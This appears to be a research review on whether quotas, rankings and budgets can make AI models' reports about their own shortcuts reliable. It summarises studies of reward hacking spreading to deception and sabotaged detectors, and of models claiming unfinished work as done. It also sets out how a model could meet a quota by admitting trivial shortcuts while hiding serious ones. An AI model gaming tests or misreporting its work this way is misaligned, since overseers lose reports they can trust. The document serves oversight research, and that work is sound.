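With 400 tasks in each average, a rho of 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.98 between the averages, and a rho of 0.01 still gives 0.80. Behaviour scores can therefore correlate strongly even when individual tasks correlate very weakly. But these weak correlations still matter, since a rho of 0.01 makes 1,000 tasks equivalent to only 91 independent ones.

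Deception also fitted the common pattern less well than most of the other behaviours. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.65, while six of the other seven ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Gemma-4-31B's overall score changed by only 0.08, but its deception score rose by 0.43. A developer who looked for general misbehaviour and found little could easily miss a model that had become less honest. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because the two AI judges agreed only modestly with a human annotator about what counted as deception. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any behaviour, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have reached too little of its unusual architecture. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between training runs.

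Other recent studies have found limits to the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little corrective training quickly reverses emergent misalignment, but much of that apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user, raised other measures of misalignment by less than five percentage points. Domingues and colleagues, however, found a substantial average shift of 0.33 from sycophancy, one of their 13 datasets. The two studies used different data and tests, so their results may differ only because some sycophantic examples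 generalise and others don't.

The shared error may also cover only some tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that seem to recover when developers mix benign examples into the training data or train on them afterwards, but misbehave again when a prompt contains cues from the original training context. In the three-part error model, this resembles an error shared within a group of tasks. Whether averaging helps then depends on how the developer's tasks are divided among such groups. If the cue is a request for Python code and all 1,000 tasks are Python repairs, they all belong to the same group.

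*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for a common mechanism inside the models by ranking their attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, by their association with misalignment. Three of the five top-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. However, heads in the same location may do different jobs in different models, and Rao and colleagues found that other proposed internal signatures did not consistently track misbehaviour during training. The behavioural evidence for a shared cause is currently stronger than the evidence about what that cause is.

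### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Few developers would train a model on deliberately harmful answers, but reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, is harder to avoid. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) showed that reward hacking can have similar effects. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to fake a passing test, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs where those tricks worked. Once the model began to hack, its misconduct increased on every evaluation. It gave deceptive answers about its goals and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to write detectors for reward hacking, it produced ones that were only 65% as effective as normal. Control runs that penalised hacking showed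 no such increase in misconduct.

In the same study, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat, but as much as 70% of the misalignment remained on tasks where it acted through tools, so its good answers in conversation were poor evidence of how it would behave on those tasks. The study also found that adding one line to the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable, known as an inoculation prompt, cut the final misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The same rate of hacking can thus lead to very different amounts of misconduct on other tasks, and a developer can't infer the size of the error shared across tasks from the number of hacks.

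Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting before they ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. They scored misalignment on ten measures, including scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misalignment rose when the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompts lowered the scores to about the level of models that did not hack. In a separate 2026 replication, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from these prompts on the models they tested.

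Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. In interviews, the model then spoke well of hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five. Its stated attitude poorly predicted its behaviour on other tasks. The experiment covered one model and one training environment, and the synthetic documents were tiny in volume compared with the model's original training data.

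*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned reward hacking in a small test environment also cheated on two other coding benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCode. They cheated less often on LeetCode, where the problems are harder and a successful cheat may be harder to write. A common tendency can therefore produce different error rates on different tasks. The shared error B is an average over tasks, so this variation belongs in the task-specific part of the error.

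Cheating can carry over from one task to the next without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents a programming problem with a faulty test, then a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid measured cheating, not reports about it, but the drop from 70% to 39% suggests that some correlation between tasks comes from the conversation. A developer can remove most of this correlation by starting each task in a new conversation,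 but that won't remove a habit stored in the model's weights.

### Overselling on work that is hard to check

These experiments concern what models do more than what they report. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is closer to the question because it describes what models write about their own work. In the researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often left parts of large tasks undone and then claimed to have finished. They described skipped work as a "documented limitation" or left it for the future, and almost never volunteered that they might have done a poor job. The problems were worst on difficult tasks that were hard to check by program, and on some of these the models cheated well over half the time.

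All of these errors make the model look better than it is. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in their collection of false claims. Averaging does not cancel errors that mostly point one way, whatever produces them. Redwood Research suggests that the cause is a fairly general drive to appear successful, made up of many habits that earned reward in training, and doubts that the models have any single coherent goal. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that failures on hard tasks look incoherent, because a model can fail in a different way on every attempt and still describe each failure too favourably. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found reward-seeking late in one model's training, which could be a related common cause.

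The post also reports that when the researcher asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The slant may therefore be much larger in the summaries that models volunteer than in their answers to direct questions. A general disposition can also help the developer, since training a model to be honest about one kind of admission can carry over to others.

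This is one researcher's experience of using the models for unusually hard and autonomous work, and the post doesn't include a count of how many reports were wrong. Both models now have successors. In the post, the researcher gave about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

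### Dispositions that rise and fall together

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, looked for a common factor in ordinary released models. They put 24 models from nine companies through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as strategic deception, flattery and resistance to manipulation. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating on a sample of 50 scenarios. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs of behaviours. One factor explained 60.2% of the variation, and the next explained 7.8%.

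Strategic deception followed this common factor more closely than any other behaviour, whereas deception was among the worst fits in the fine-tuning experiments of Domingues and colleagues. The difference may come from the models studied. Companies usually train their products for both honesty and safety, so models from a company that invests more in training will tend to score better on both. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could produce the pattern even if the behaviours have no deeper connection.

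General capability may also explain part of the common factor. It accounted for about 52% of the factor's variation among the 19 models with a published capability score. A developer who knows how capable a model is could in principle correct for that part. The sample is also small, with fewer models than behaviours, and a single judge scored every model. If that judge consistently scored some models more favourably because of their style, this bias would look like a common disposition.

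### How large the correlation could be

Petrova and Burden's result gives a rough range for rho between single tasks. Their analysis kept 877 scenarios, or about 24 for each behaviour. If scenarios testing the same behaviour are no more correlated than scenarios testing different ones, the formula for two averages applies with k = 24, and a correlation of 0.54 between behaviours implies a rho of about 0.05. If instead all the scenarios for a behaviour give a model exactly the same score, averaging them has no effect, and rho between tasks that test different behaviours is 0.54. On these figures, 1,000 tasks are equivalent to somewhere between 2 and 20 independent ones.

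This range is probably too high for many developers, because it assumes the next model is a random draw from the whole market. A developer who has already audited several models from the same training process can subtract their average slant, which leaves only the variation between runs. Misalignment scores in the five runs by Jose and Stastny ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, which hints at how large that variation might be. If the rate of a yes-or-no error varied by the same amount between runs, its variance would be about 0.002, compared with a total variance of about 0.21 for a single answer, so rho would be about 0.01. This only indicates the scale, because the scores are not error rates for reports. The true figure would be larger if some runs learned to hack and others did not, as in the earlier example of a process that yields either an accurate model or a denier.

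A rho anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5 is therefore consistent with the evidence. The evidence doesn't rule out a lower value for a careful training process, but it gives no reason to assume one. With the total variance of 0.10 used earlier, a rho of 0.01 would typically put the count of shortcuts off by about 33 in 1,000 tasks. The developer could still distinguish a model that admits its 200 shortcuts from one that denies them all. At a rho of 0.5, the typical error would be about 220, and the developer could not make even that distinction from the count.

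The easiest way to improve on this range is to calculate the correlation between single scenarios directly instead of inferring it from averages. This needs no new experiment, because Petrova and Burden released their scores for individual scenarios. The result would be a figure for general conduct across the market, but not for reports.

For a direct estimate, researchers need reports that they already know to be true or false. The programming environment of Jose and Stastny suits this because a program can detect many of the hacks it permits. Researchers could train several models in the same way, have each attempt the same n problems m times, and ask after every attempt whether it took a shortcut. They would record each error with its sign and average the errors for each model. The variance of those averages between models is var(B) plus the two terms that shrink as tasks and runs are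 added. Researchers can estimate those two terms from the variation within each model and subtract them to get var(B). Dividing var(B) by the total variance of a single report gives rho. Hägele and colleagues already have the reruns this study needs, but they would have to replace their multiple-choice questions with reports and keep the signs. Domingues and colleagues would have to repeat each fine-tune with several random seeds and add questions about the model's own work.

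Training enough models is the expensive part. If slants follow a normal distribution, five training runs give a 95% confidence interval for var(B) that runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. If the estimated rho is 0.01, the true value could then be anywhere from roughly 0.004 to 0.08, so 1,000 tasks might be equivalent to 200 independent ones or only 12. With 20 runs, the interval narrows to between about 0.6 and 2.1 times the estimate.

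Even a precise estimate of rho from such an experiment might be too low for the work that developers most want reports on. The experiment uses programming problems with detectable hacks, which are easy to check, but Redwood Research saw the most overselling where checking was hard. To estimate rho for such work, experts would have to establish the truth by hand for a sample of difficult tasks, and repeat this for each separately trained model.

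## Quotas on reports: the theorem that needs independent tasks

A quota fixes how often a model may file each kind of report over a set of tasks. Institutions already use quotas on people whose judgement they cannot check case by case. A university's grading curve, for example, stops a lenient instructor from giving every student an A, so the instructor has to choose which students deserve one. A developer could require a model to admit to shortcuts on exactly 200 of every 1,000 coding tasks, and the model would have to choose which 200. The most exact form of the averaging argument is a theorem about such quotas. It guarantees that nearly all the reports will be honest, provided that the tasks are independent and the model has a reason to admit to shortcuts on the tasks where it took them.

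### The linking mechanism

Jackson and Sonnenschein's 2007 theorem starts with a single decision that depends on what each participant privately wants, which economists call the participant's type. A decision rule specifies an outcome for each combination of types, but participants may lie about their types to get an outcome they prefer.

The linking mechanism joins K copies of the decision. Each participant's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs on the copies. Each participant learns its type on every copy, then submits a list of K reported types. Each type must appear in the list as often as its known probability predicts, rounded to a whole number of copies. The mechanism applies the decision rule to the reports as though they were true.

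In the coding example, the model is the only participant, and each task is a copy of the same decision problem. The model's type on a task is either "took a shortcut" or "clean", and the decision is whether to flag the task or accept it. The rule flags a task when the model admits a shortcut. If shortcuts have a one-in-five chance on each task, the quota for 1,000 tasks is 200 admissions. Since a type is what the participant knows or believes, a quota can at most secure honest reports, which may still be false if the model is mistaken.

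The theorem assumes that types are independent from one copy to the next, and that the designer knows the probability of each type. For the developer, this means knowing that the rate is 20% and that a shortcut on one task doesn't make shortcuts on the others more or less likely.

### Why the quota leaves few lies

Suppose the model took a shortcut on task 12 but not on task 80, and reports the reverse. The quota allows this because the number of admissions stays the same. Jackson and Sonnenschein exclude such swaps by requiring the decision rule to be efficient. If a participant could gain by rearranging its true types among the copies, a rule with that rearrangement built in would make the participant better off and the others no worse off, so the original rule would not be efficient. A participant therefore has no reason to shuffle its reports, and lies only when the quota prevents it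 from telling the truth on every copy.

If the copies are independent, the law of large numbers makes the fraction of reports that must be false shrink towards zero as K grows.

With a single participant, only this second step needs independence. Whether the model gains by swapping its answers on tasks 12 and 80 depends on its payoffs on those two tasks, not on the pattern of shortcuts on the other 998. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) proves a limit on wrong decisions that applies to every possible list of true types, however it arose. Correlation between tasks therefore doesn't weaken the incentive against shuffling, but it can make the true frequencies differ greatly from the quota. With several participants, correlation can also affect incentives, because each participant's best report depends on what it expects the others to report.

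### A correction for three or more types

Jackson and Sonnenschein originally claimed that participants would tell as few lies as the quota allows. Their proof showed only that participants would not shuffle their true types. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that the two properties differ when there are more than two types.

Their counterexample has one participant, three copies, and three equally likely types, A, B and C. The participant's true types are A, A and B, but the quota requires one report of each. It could satisfy the quota with a single lie by reporting A, C, B. But if it dislikes the outcome for C strongly enough when its type is A, it will prefer to report A, B, C, which contains two lies.

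In a coding version, the types are "clean", "minor shortcut" and "serious shortcut", which lead to no action, a quick check and a full rewrite. The model did two tasks cleanly and took a minor shortcut on the third. Suppose it loses 10 points if clean work is rewritten, 1 point if clean work is checked, and 2 points if work that only needed a check is rewritten. If the model reports one clean task as a serious shortcut, it tells only one lie but loses 10 points. If it reports that task as a minor shortcut and the real minor shortcut as serious, it tells two lies but loses only 3 points, so it tells two lies.

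The corrected limit is

number of false reports ≤ (number of types − 1) × K × distance

The distance measures how far the true frequencies are from the quota. It is the sum of the excess shares of all types that are more common in truth than the quota allows. In the example, type A makes up two-thirds of the true list but only one-third of the quota, and no other type is in excess, so the distance is one-third. The limit is 2 × 3 × 1/3, or two lies, which is how many the participant tells.

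The multiplier comes from the way false reports link together. If each false report is drawn as an arrow from the true type to the reported type, the arrows form chains, such as A to B to C, and the number of chains is K times the distance. A participant gains nothing from a chain that returns to its starting point, because that only shuffles its true types. Each chain therefore visits each type at most once, so its number of arrows is at most the number of types minus one. With two types the multiplier is 1, so the original claim was correct for yes-or-no reports. With more types the theorem still holds, because the distance shrinks to zero on independent tasks while the multiplier stays fixed.

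The correction does make detailed reports more expensive. For a single participant and K independent tasks, Ball and Kattwinkel show that the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(number of types − 1)^1.5 / (2√K)

Over 1,000 tasks, the limit is 1.6% for yes-or-no reports. If the model instead rated each shortcut on a ten-point scale, and the developer responded differently to each rating, the limit would be 27 times higher, at 43%. Lowering it to 1.6% would take 729,000 tasks. No general guarantee could be lower than the formula's by more than a factor of about 1.25. If the decision rule involves no randomness, however, Ball and Kattwinkel can replace the number of types in the formula with the number of different decisions. A developer who only flags or accepts tasks can therefore rely on the yes-or-no figure, however many kinds of shortcut the model distinguishes.

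### 200 admissions in 1,000 tasks

Assume for now that the model lies only when the quota forces it to. On independent tasks, the true number of shortcuts will vary a little around 200. If the model takes 212 shortcuts, it must deny 12 of them, and if it takes 188, it must report 12 that it did not take. On average, the quota forces about 10 false reports in 1,000.

Now suppose training is equally likely to produce a careful model, which takes shortcuts on 5% of tasks, or a careless one, which takes them on 35%. Before training, the chance of a shortcut on any given task is still 20%, so the quota for 1,000 tasks is still 200. But the careful model takes only about 50 shortcuts and has to invent 150 more, while the careless model takes about 350 and has to deny 150. Either way, about 15% of the reports are false. Over 10,000 tasks, the quota forces about 1,500 false reports, which is still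 15%.

The table gives the average number of false reports the quota forces and the limit from Ball and Kattwinkel's formula. The fourth column is for a process that produces models with a shortcut rate of either 18% or 22%.

| Tasks | Limit for independent tasks | Independent, rate of 20% | Rate of 18% or 22% | Rate of 5% or 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 10 | 21 | 150 |
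| 10,000 | 50 | 32 | 200 | 1,500 |

The correlation between shortcuts on two tasks is 0.14 when the shortcut rate is either 5% or 35%, and 0.0025 when it is either 18% or 22%. Even the smaller correlation doubles the number of forced errors on 1,000 tasks and multiplies it by six on 10,000. These correlations are in what the model did rather than in its reporting errors, but they prevent averaging from helping, just as correlated reporting errors would.

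Under the quota, the reliability of an answer also depends on which model gave it. Only 50 of the careful model's 200 admissions are true. All of the careless model's admissions are true, but 150 of its 800 denials are false. Both models file exactly 200 admissions, so the developer can't tell from the total which one it has.

Real models' cheating rates differ enough for this to matter. peralice measured rates of about 10% and 30% for two models, and a quota of 20% would force about 100 false reports per thousand from each. Models from the same training process probably have more similar rates. If their shortcut rates varied as much as the misalignment scores in Jose and Stastny's five runs, a quota set at the average rate would force about 37 false reports per thousand. That might be tolerable, but the share of false reports would not fall as the developer added tasks.

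### A misjudged rate

The developer can describe the same problem without mentioning correlation. As in the two-stage picture from de Finetti's theorem, training fixes the model's shortcut rate, and the developer has set the quota for a different rate.

Ball and Kattwinkel bound the share of wrong decisions that such a mistake can cause. As the number of tasks grows, this share is at most the distance between the true distribution of types and the one used to set the quota, multiplied by one less than the number of types. For yes-or-no reports, the share equals this bound, so a quota that is wrong by 15 percentage points produces 15% wrong decisions.

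If the developer replaced the exact quota with a range, such as 50 to 350 admissions, a model that avoids being flagged would always file 50, so one with 350 shortcuts could hide 300 of them. The developer could instead run a pilot, asking about some tasks with a promise that the answers will have no consequences, and then base the quota for the rest on those answers. But a participant who understands the plan will deny shortcuts in the pilot to get a lower quota later. Training would teach a model to do this only if reward from the later tasks also reinforced its answers in the pilot, and a developer might be able to prevent that reinforcement.

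Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, without payments, no way of linking the decisions can reach the desired outcome for every distribution in even a small range, however many tasks there are. The only exception is when the desired rule always gives the participant one of its favourite outcomes, so it has no reason to lie. In all other cases, a participant can gain by acting as though its types came from a slightly different distribution. They also show that no other linking scheme can guarantee a smaller error than the simple quota when the distribution is misjudged. The developer therefore needs better evidence about the rate, which it cannot get just by redesigning the quota.

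A shared error in the model's beliefs has the same effect as a misjudged rate. Take the model that takes 200 shortcuts but sincerely regards 150 of them, the special-case fixes, as legitimate. The true rate is 20%, so the developer's quota of 200 is correct. But the model believes it took only 50 shortcuts, so it has to admit to 150 more to meet the quota. If it picks those at random from the other 950 tasks, about 24 will be special-case fixes. That leaves about 126 false admissions and about 126 real shortcuts undisclosed. The quota therefore makes the total number of admissions correct but raises the number of untrue reports from 150, all of them sincere, to about 253.

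This assumes the model cannot tell which of its supposedly clean tasks are the most doubtful. If it can rank them, as ranking schemes require, it may make the extra admissions about the special-case fixes, and the quota could improve its reports considerably.

### Putting the admissions on the right tasks

Where the model places its admissions depends on its payoffs. The original theorem is of little help to the developer here, because its efficiency condition concerns the participants' own preferences. When the only participant is a model that would rather not be flagged, the efficient rule is never to flag it.

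Counting the developer as a second participant does not solve this, because the developer's payoff depends on something only the model knows. Ball and Kattwinkel give an example in which two people must decide whether to provide a public good. The first person knows what the good is worth to each of them, and each value is equally likely to be −2, 1 or 3. Providing the good is efficient when the values add up to zero or more, which happens two-thirds of the time. The first person wants it whenever their own value is positive, also two-thirds of the time. Both policies provide the good equally often, so the first person can satisfy the quota and still get their own way on every decision. A model could similarly fill its quota with admissions of trivial shortcuts while hiding the serious ones.

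The condition that matters more generally is cyclical monotonicity. Give each type the outcome that the decision rule assigns to it, and add up the payoffs. The rule is cyclically monotone if no reshuffling of those outcomes among the types would make the total higher. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, with independent tasks and a correct quota, these are exactly the rules that quotas can put into effect as the number of tasks grows. For any other rule, no linking scheme works, even one with payments. For flags and shortcuts, the condition reduces to

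cost of a flag on a shortcut task ≤ cost of a flag on a clean task

The model loses points for each flag. Since it has to accept 200 flags, it will put them where it loses the fewest points. If it loses 6 points for a flag on a shortcut task and 10 for a flag on a clean one, it does best by admitting its real shortcuts. If the penalties are reversed, it does best by putting all 200 admissions on clean tasks, which makes 400 reports false.

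A fixed bonus for each admission cannot correct a model that would rather admit to an imaginary shortcut than a real one. If the model denies the real shortcut and admits to the imaginary one, it collects the same single bonus as it would by reporting both honestly. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) gives the general form of this argument, which goes back to a 1987 result by Rochet. When the designer adds up the incentives around any cycle of misreports, the payments cancel, leaving only the payoffs that depend on the true types.

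### Would a trained model meet the condition?

Consider a model that responds only to reward, and a grader that sees only the test results and the model's answer. On tasks where the tests pass, the grader cannot distinguish a shortcut from clean work, so a flag lowers the model's reward equally on both. The condition then holds only as a tie. Honest reporting is one of the model's best strategies, but it earns no more reward than admitting to shortcuts on 200 tasks picked at random. Ball and Kattwinkel's guarantee covers every best strategy only when the condition holds strictly, meaning that misplaced admissions leave the participant worse off. Still, if earlier training has left the model even slightly inclined towards honesty, the quota gives it no reason to abandon that inclination.

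Reviewing the flagged tasks can make matters worse. Suppose the model loses 1 point per flag for the delay, and a reviewer who confirms a shortcut also takes away the 10 points the model earned for passing the tests. The model then loses 11 points for flagging a shortcut task and only 1 for flagging a clean one. A model that has to file 200 admissions will file them on clean tasks. The developer could reverse this by deducting more than another 10 points for each false admission, but would then have to check the flagged tasks reliably.

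The condition is more likely to hold if the model benefits from deserved flags. For example, the developer might let the model redo flagged tasks before running a second, hidden set of tests. A second attempt could fix a solution that only special-cased the visible tests, but would waste effort on one that was already correct. This works only to the extent that the hidden tests catch shortcuts, so the reward still has to depend partly on whether the model took one.

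When the condition holds strictly, the developer may not need a quota. Ball and Kattwinkel compare quotas with prices, and reward can serve as a price. If the model loses 6 points by flagging a shortcut task and 10 by flagging a clean one, a bonus of 8 per flag makes it worthwhile to flag every shortcut and nothing else. The same bonus works for the careful model and the careless one, because it doesn't depend on how many shortcuts there are. But the developer has to know roughly how many points the model loses per flag. With a bonus of 5 the model would flag nothing, and with a bonus of 11 it would flag all 1,000 tasks. A quota requires the developer to know the rate of shortcuts but not the exact losses, and a small mistake in the rate causes only a few errors. The better choice depends on whether the developer can estimate the rate or the losses more accurately.

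The main theorem also assumes that the participant knows its type on every task before it reports on any of them, whereas a model usually reports as soon as it finishes each task. Ball and Kattwinkel show that a participant who reports task by task may save some kinds of report for later. In one of their examples, which has at least three types and many ties, this leads to wrong decisions at least a third of the time, however little the participant discounts the future. If the condition holds strictly, the errors vanish as the participant becomes more patient, but possibly very slowly. A model that starts every task in a new conversation cannot count the admissions it has already made. Training could still teach it when to admit a shortcut, but its total would equal 200 only on average.

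### Biases that a quota removes

The case for quotas is stronger when the developer's main uncertainty is about the model's motives. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) studies a decision-maker who relies on an expert for evidence. The expert's payoff is the decision-maker's payoff plus a bias that depends on the action taken but not on the facts. The main example is a manager who wants the firm to do well but also has a preferred size for their division. If the chief executive commits to cutting 10% of the division whatever the evaluations show, the manager can no longer influence its size. The manager then only wants to identify the right people to cut, which the chief executive wants too.

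The same reasoning applies to a model that shares the developer's interest in correct flags but also dislikes every flag by some fixed amount. If the model must flag 200 of 1,000 tasks, the dislike adds up to the same total whichever tasks it flags. Only the shared interest in correct flags then affects its choice, so cyclical monotonicity holds strictly. Without the quota, the dislike could slant every report in the same direction. The quota removes that influence, and the developer doesn't need to know how strong the dislike is. Bergemann, Gan and Li mention a generative AI agent as one possible application, if its rewards during training depended on the style of its output and not on the underlying facts.

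They also allow for uncertainty about what evidence the expert could provide. They judge each decision rule by its worst-case regret, the most it could fall short of what the decision-maker would have achieved if they had known the expert's bias and available evidence. A decision-maker who takes the best action after seeing the evidence can do very badly by this standard. For example, if the developer accepts all work that shows no sign of a shortcut, a model biased against flags will document as little as possible. Threatening to punish anything short of the best evidence works if the developer knows what the model can provide, but backfires if the model cannot meet the demand.

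Bergemann, Gan and Li prove that the best rule is a quota, rather than a compromise between acting on the evidence and giving the expert a reason to provide it. The quota removes the expert's incentive to withhold useful evidence, and in return the decision-maker accepts some wrong decisions. With two possible actions, the best quota balances the worst error from choosing one action too often against the worst error from choosing it too rarely.

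This result is less general than the word "robust" might suggest. It assumes that the expert commits in advance to a way of producing evidence and cannot lie about what the evidence shows, so it applies more directly to how an AI system documents its work than to its answers about shortcuts. It also assumes that the expert and the decision-maker agree on the probabilities of the possible facts. The proof therefore shows that the quota is robust to an unknown bias, but not to an unknown shortcut rate.

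The bias must also be the same whatever the facts are. A model that loses more from a flag when the shortcut is real, as in the review example, violates this condition. If the bias can depend on the facts in any way, a quota is still optimal, but the best quota is the one the decision-maker would choose with only the minimum evidence that the expert is certain to have. When there is no such minimum, the best quota is to make the same decision every time. If shortcuts occur on 20% of tasks, and a missed shortcut is as bad as a mistaken flag, the developer would accept all 1,000 tasks and ignore the reports.

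## Rankings and caps: what survives a shared slant

A developer who can read only a few dozen logs may care more about which tasks to check first than about the total number of shortcuts. The developer can choose those tasks by comparing the model's reports, even if the model slants every report, because subtracting one report from another removes any slant they share.

### Five shortcuts and one slant

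Suppose the model took shortcuts on five tasks, with true severities of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and understates each by 3. On a scale that allows negative scores, it reports −2, 0, 1, 4 and 6. The average is 1.8 instead of 4.8, but the order of the tasks and the gaps between them are correct. If the developer audits the task reported as a 4 and finds that it deserves a 7, adding 3 to every report restores all five severities. If the scale stopped at zero, the two mildest shortcuts would both score 0, and the developer could not tell them apart.

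Now suppose the errors are independent: +3, −2, +2, −2 and −1. The reports are 4, 1, 6, 5 and 8. The errors cancel, so the average is exactly right, but the first two tasks have swapped places and so have the next two. Auditing one task would not help estimate the error on any other. Independent errors can therefore change the order while leaving the total correct, whereas a shared slant distorts the total but preserves the order.

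The order can also stay correct when the slant grows with severity. A model that halves every severity reports 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 4.5. If the reports lie on a straight line against the truth, two audits are enough to recover the line. The order changes only when an extra point of severity adds more than a point of understatement. Suppose the model describes the three milder shortcuts accurately but takes 5 points off the 7 and 9 points off the 9, because admitting serious shortcuts loses it the most reward. It then reports 1, 3, 4, 2 and 0. The worst shortcut looks like the mildest, and a developer who works down the list will reach it last.

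### Why every type of agent ranks alike

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies a principal who delegates several decisions to an agent that knows the relevant facts. The principal has some idea of how the facts vary but doesn't know the agent's preferences. The principal therefore looks for the rules that give the best result against the worst possible agent. In the coding example, the decisions could be how many hours of expert review each task gets, with a shortcut of severity 7 deserving seven hours. The model's preferred amount of review might be lower than the developer's, higher, or the same for every task.

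Under a ranking scheme, the developer fixes a list of review hours in advance, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The model ranks the tasks by severity, and the mildest gets one hour, the next three, and so on. A model biased against review can't reduce the total hours, so it can only affect how many each task gets.

Suppose it ranks a mild task above a serious one. Swapping the two would move some hours from the mild task to the serious one. The swap does the model no harm if its preferences have what economists call increasing differences:

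U(more hours, serious task) − U(fewer hours, serious task) ≥ U(more hours, mild task) − U(fewer hours, mild task)

Here U is the model's payoff. Review may lower that payoff, so both sides can be negative, but extra hours of review must not lower it more on the serious task than on the mild one. A series of such swaps turns any ranking into the honest one without making the model worse off at any step. The developer's preferences satisfy the same condition, so the honest ranking is also the one the developer would choose. Any model that meets the condition can therefore maximize its payoff by acting as if it shared the developer's aims, even though the scheme has not changed its preferences.

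When the only choice is whether to flag a task, the increasing-differences condition reduces to the one that quotas need. It holds only as a tie if the model dislikes all review equally, and it fails if reviewers deduct reward for whatever they find. The argument also assumes that the model's preferences are the same on every task. If the model particularly dislikes review of its database code, the swap can fail even though the model would rank the other tasks honestly.

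Frankel shows that letting the model influence the list of hours as well as the ranking cannot improve the developer's guarantee if the possible agents include sufficiently extreme ones. Such an agent cares first about the total, then about the spread, and so on, and considers the facts only to break ties. It would choose nearly the same list whatever happened on the tasks, so the developer does at least as well by choosing the list without the model's input.

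An example in Frankel's working version of the paper (2011) shows how much a ranking helps. The facts are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between the action and the ideal one. Compared with treating every task alike, ranking n tasks achieves (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the gain from full information. This fraction is one-third for two tasks, two-thirds for five and 98% for 99.

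If the model has to make each decision before the next task arrives, it can't rank all the tasks. It can instead use up the numbers on the list as it goes, which Frankel calls a sequential quota. This requires a stronger assumption, because two parties who agree on which of any two known tasks is worse may still disagree on whether a middling task is worse than one neither has seen. They will agree if both have squared losses like those in the example, since each then compares the current task with the average of what is to come. Not knowing the later tasks also reduces the scheme's share of the possible gain, which falls from 50% to 30.5% with three tasks.

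### Budgets and caps

A developer who knows more about the form of the slant can give the model more freedom. Let a be the hours of review on a task and θ the hours it deserves. Suppose the model would like θ + λ hours, where λ is the same on every task but unknown to the developer, and that its loss is the squared distance from that ideal. Its payoff is

−(a − θ − λ)² = −(a − θ)² + 2λa − 2λθ − λ²

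The first term on the right is the developer's own payoff, and the model cannot affect the last two. Only the 2λa term creates a conflict between the developer and the model, and it sums across tasks to 2λ times the total hours. If the developer fixes the total hours, that sum is constant, and the model does best by maximising the developer's payoff.

The five tasks deserve 24 hours in total. With a budget of 25 hours, the model gives each task 0.2 hours more than it deserves: 1.2, 3.2, 4.2, 7.2 and 9.2. It would do the same whether its bias was toward three hours less on every task or ten hours more. In Frankel's example, a budget achieves (n − 1)/n of the possible gain for n tasks, which is 80% for five tasks, compared with 67% for a ranking. Budgets also work when tasks arrive one at a time, although they again achieve less.

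A budget works poorly when the model's ideal is about the same amount of review for every task, because the model can meet the total by giving each task an equal share. If the model's ideal hours are a linear function of the developer's, Frankel's solution is to also fix the total of the squared hours, which sets both the average and the spread. The model can then choose only which tasks get more hours. Where some tasks carry more weight for both the developer and the model, the developer can fix weighted totals instead. Rankings are harder to adapt. For example, if one of two tasks matters twice as much as the other, the best ranking scheme has to set some of the hours by lottery.

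A developer who knows the direction of the bias can replace the fixed total with a one-sided limit. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that when an agent has constant biases, a ceiling on the weighted average of its actions can be exactly optimal. For a model biased toward too little review, the equivalent is a floor. Suppose the model would give each task three hours less than it deserves, and the floor is an average of five hours. On the original five tasks, the floor works like the budget. If each task deserved five hours more, the model would give an average of 6.8 hours, which is above the floor, so every task would get three hours too few, compared with 4.8 hours too few under the fixed budget.

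The weights can also account for known differences in bias. If λ varies between tasks, the conflict is over the sum of each task's λ times its hours, so a developer who knows each λ can use it as the weight and limit that sum directly.

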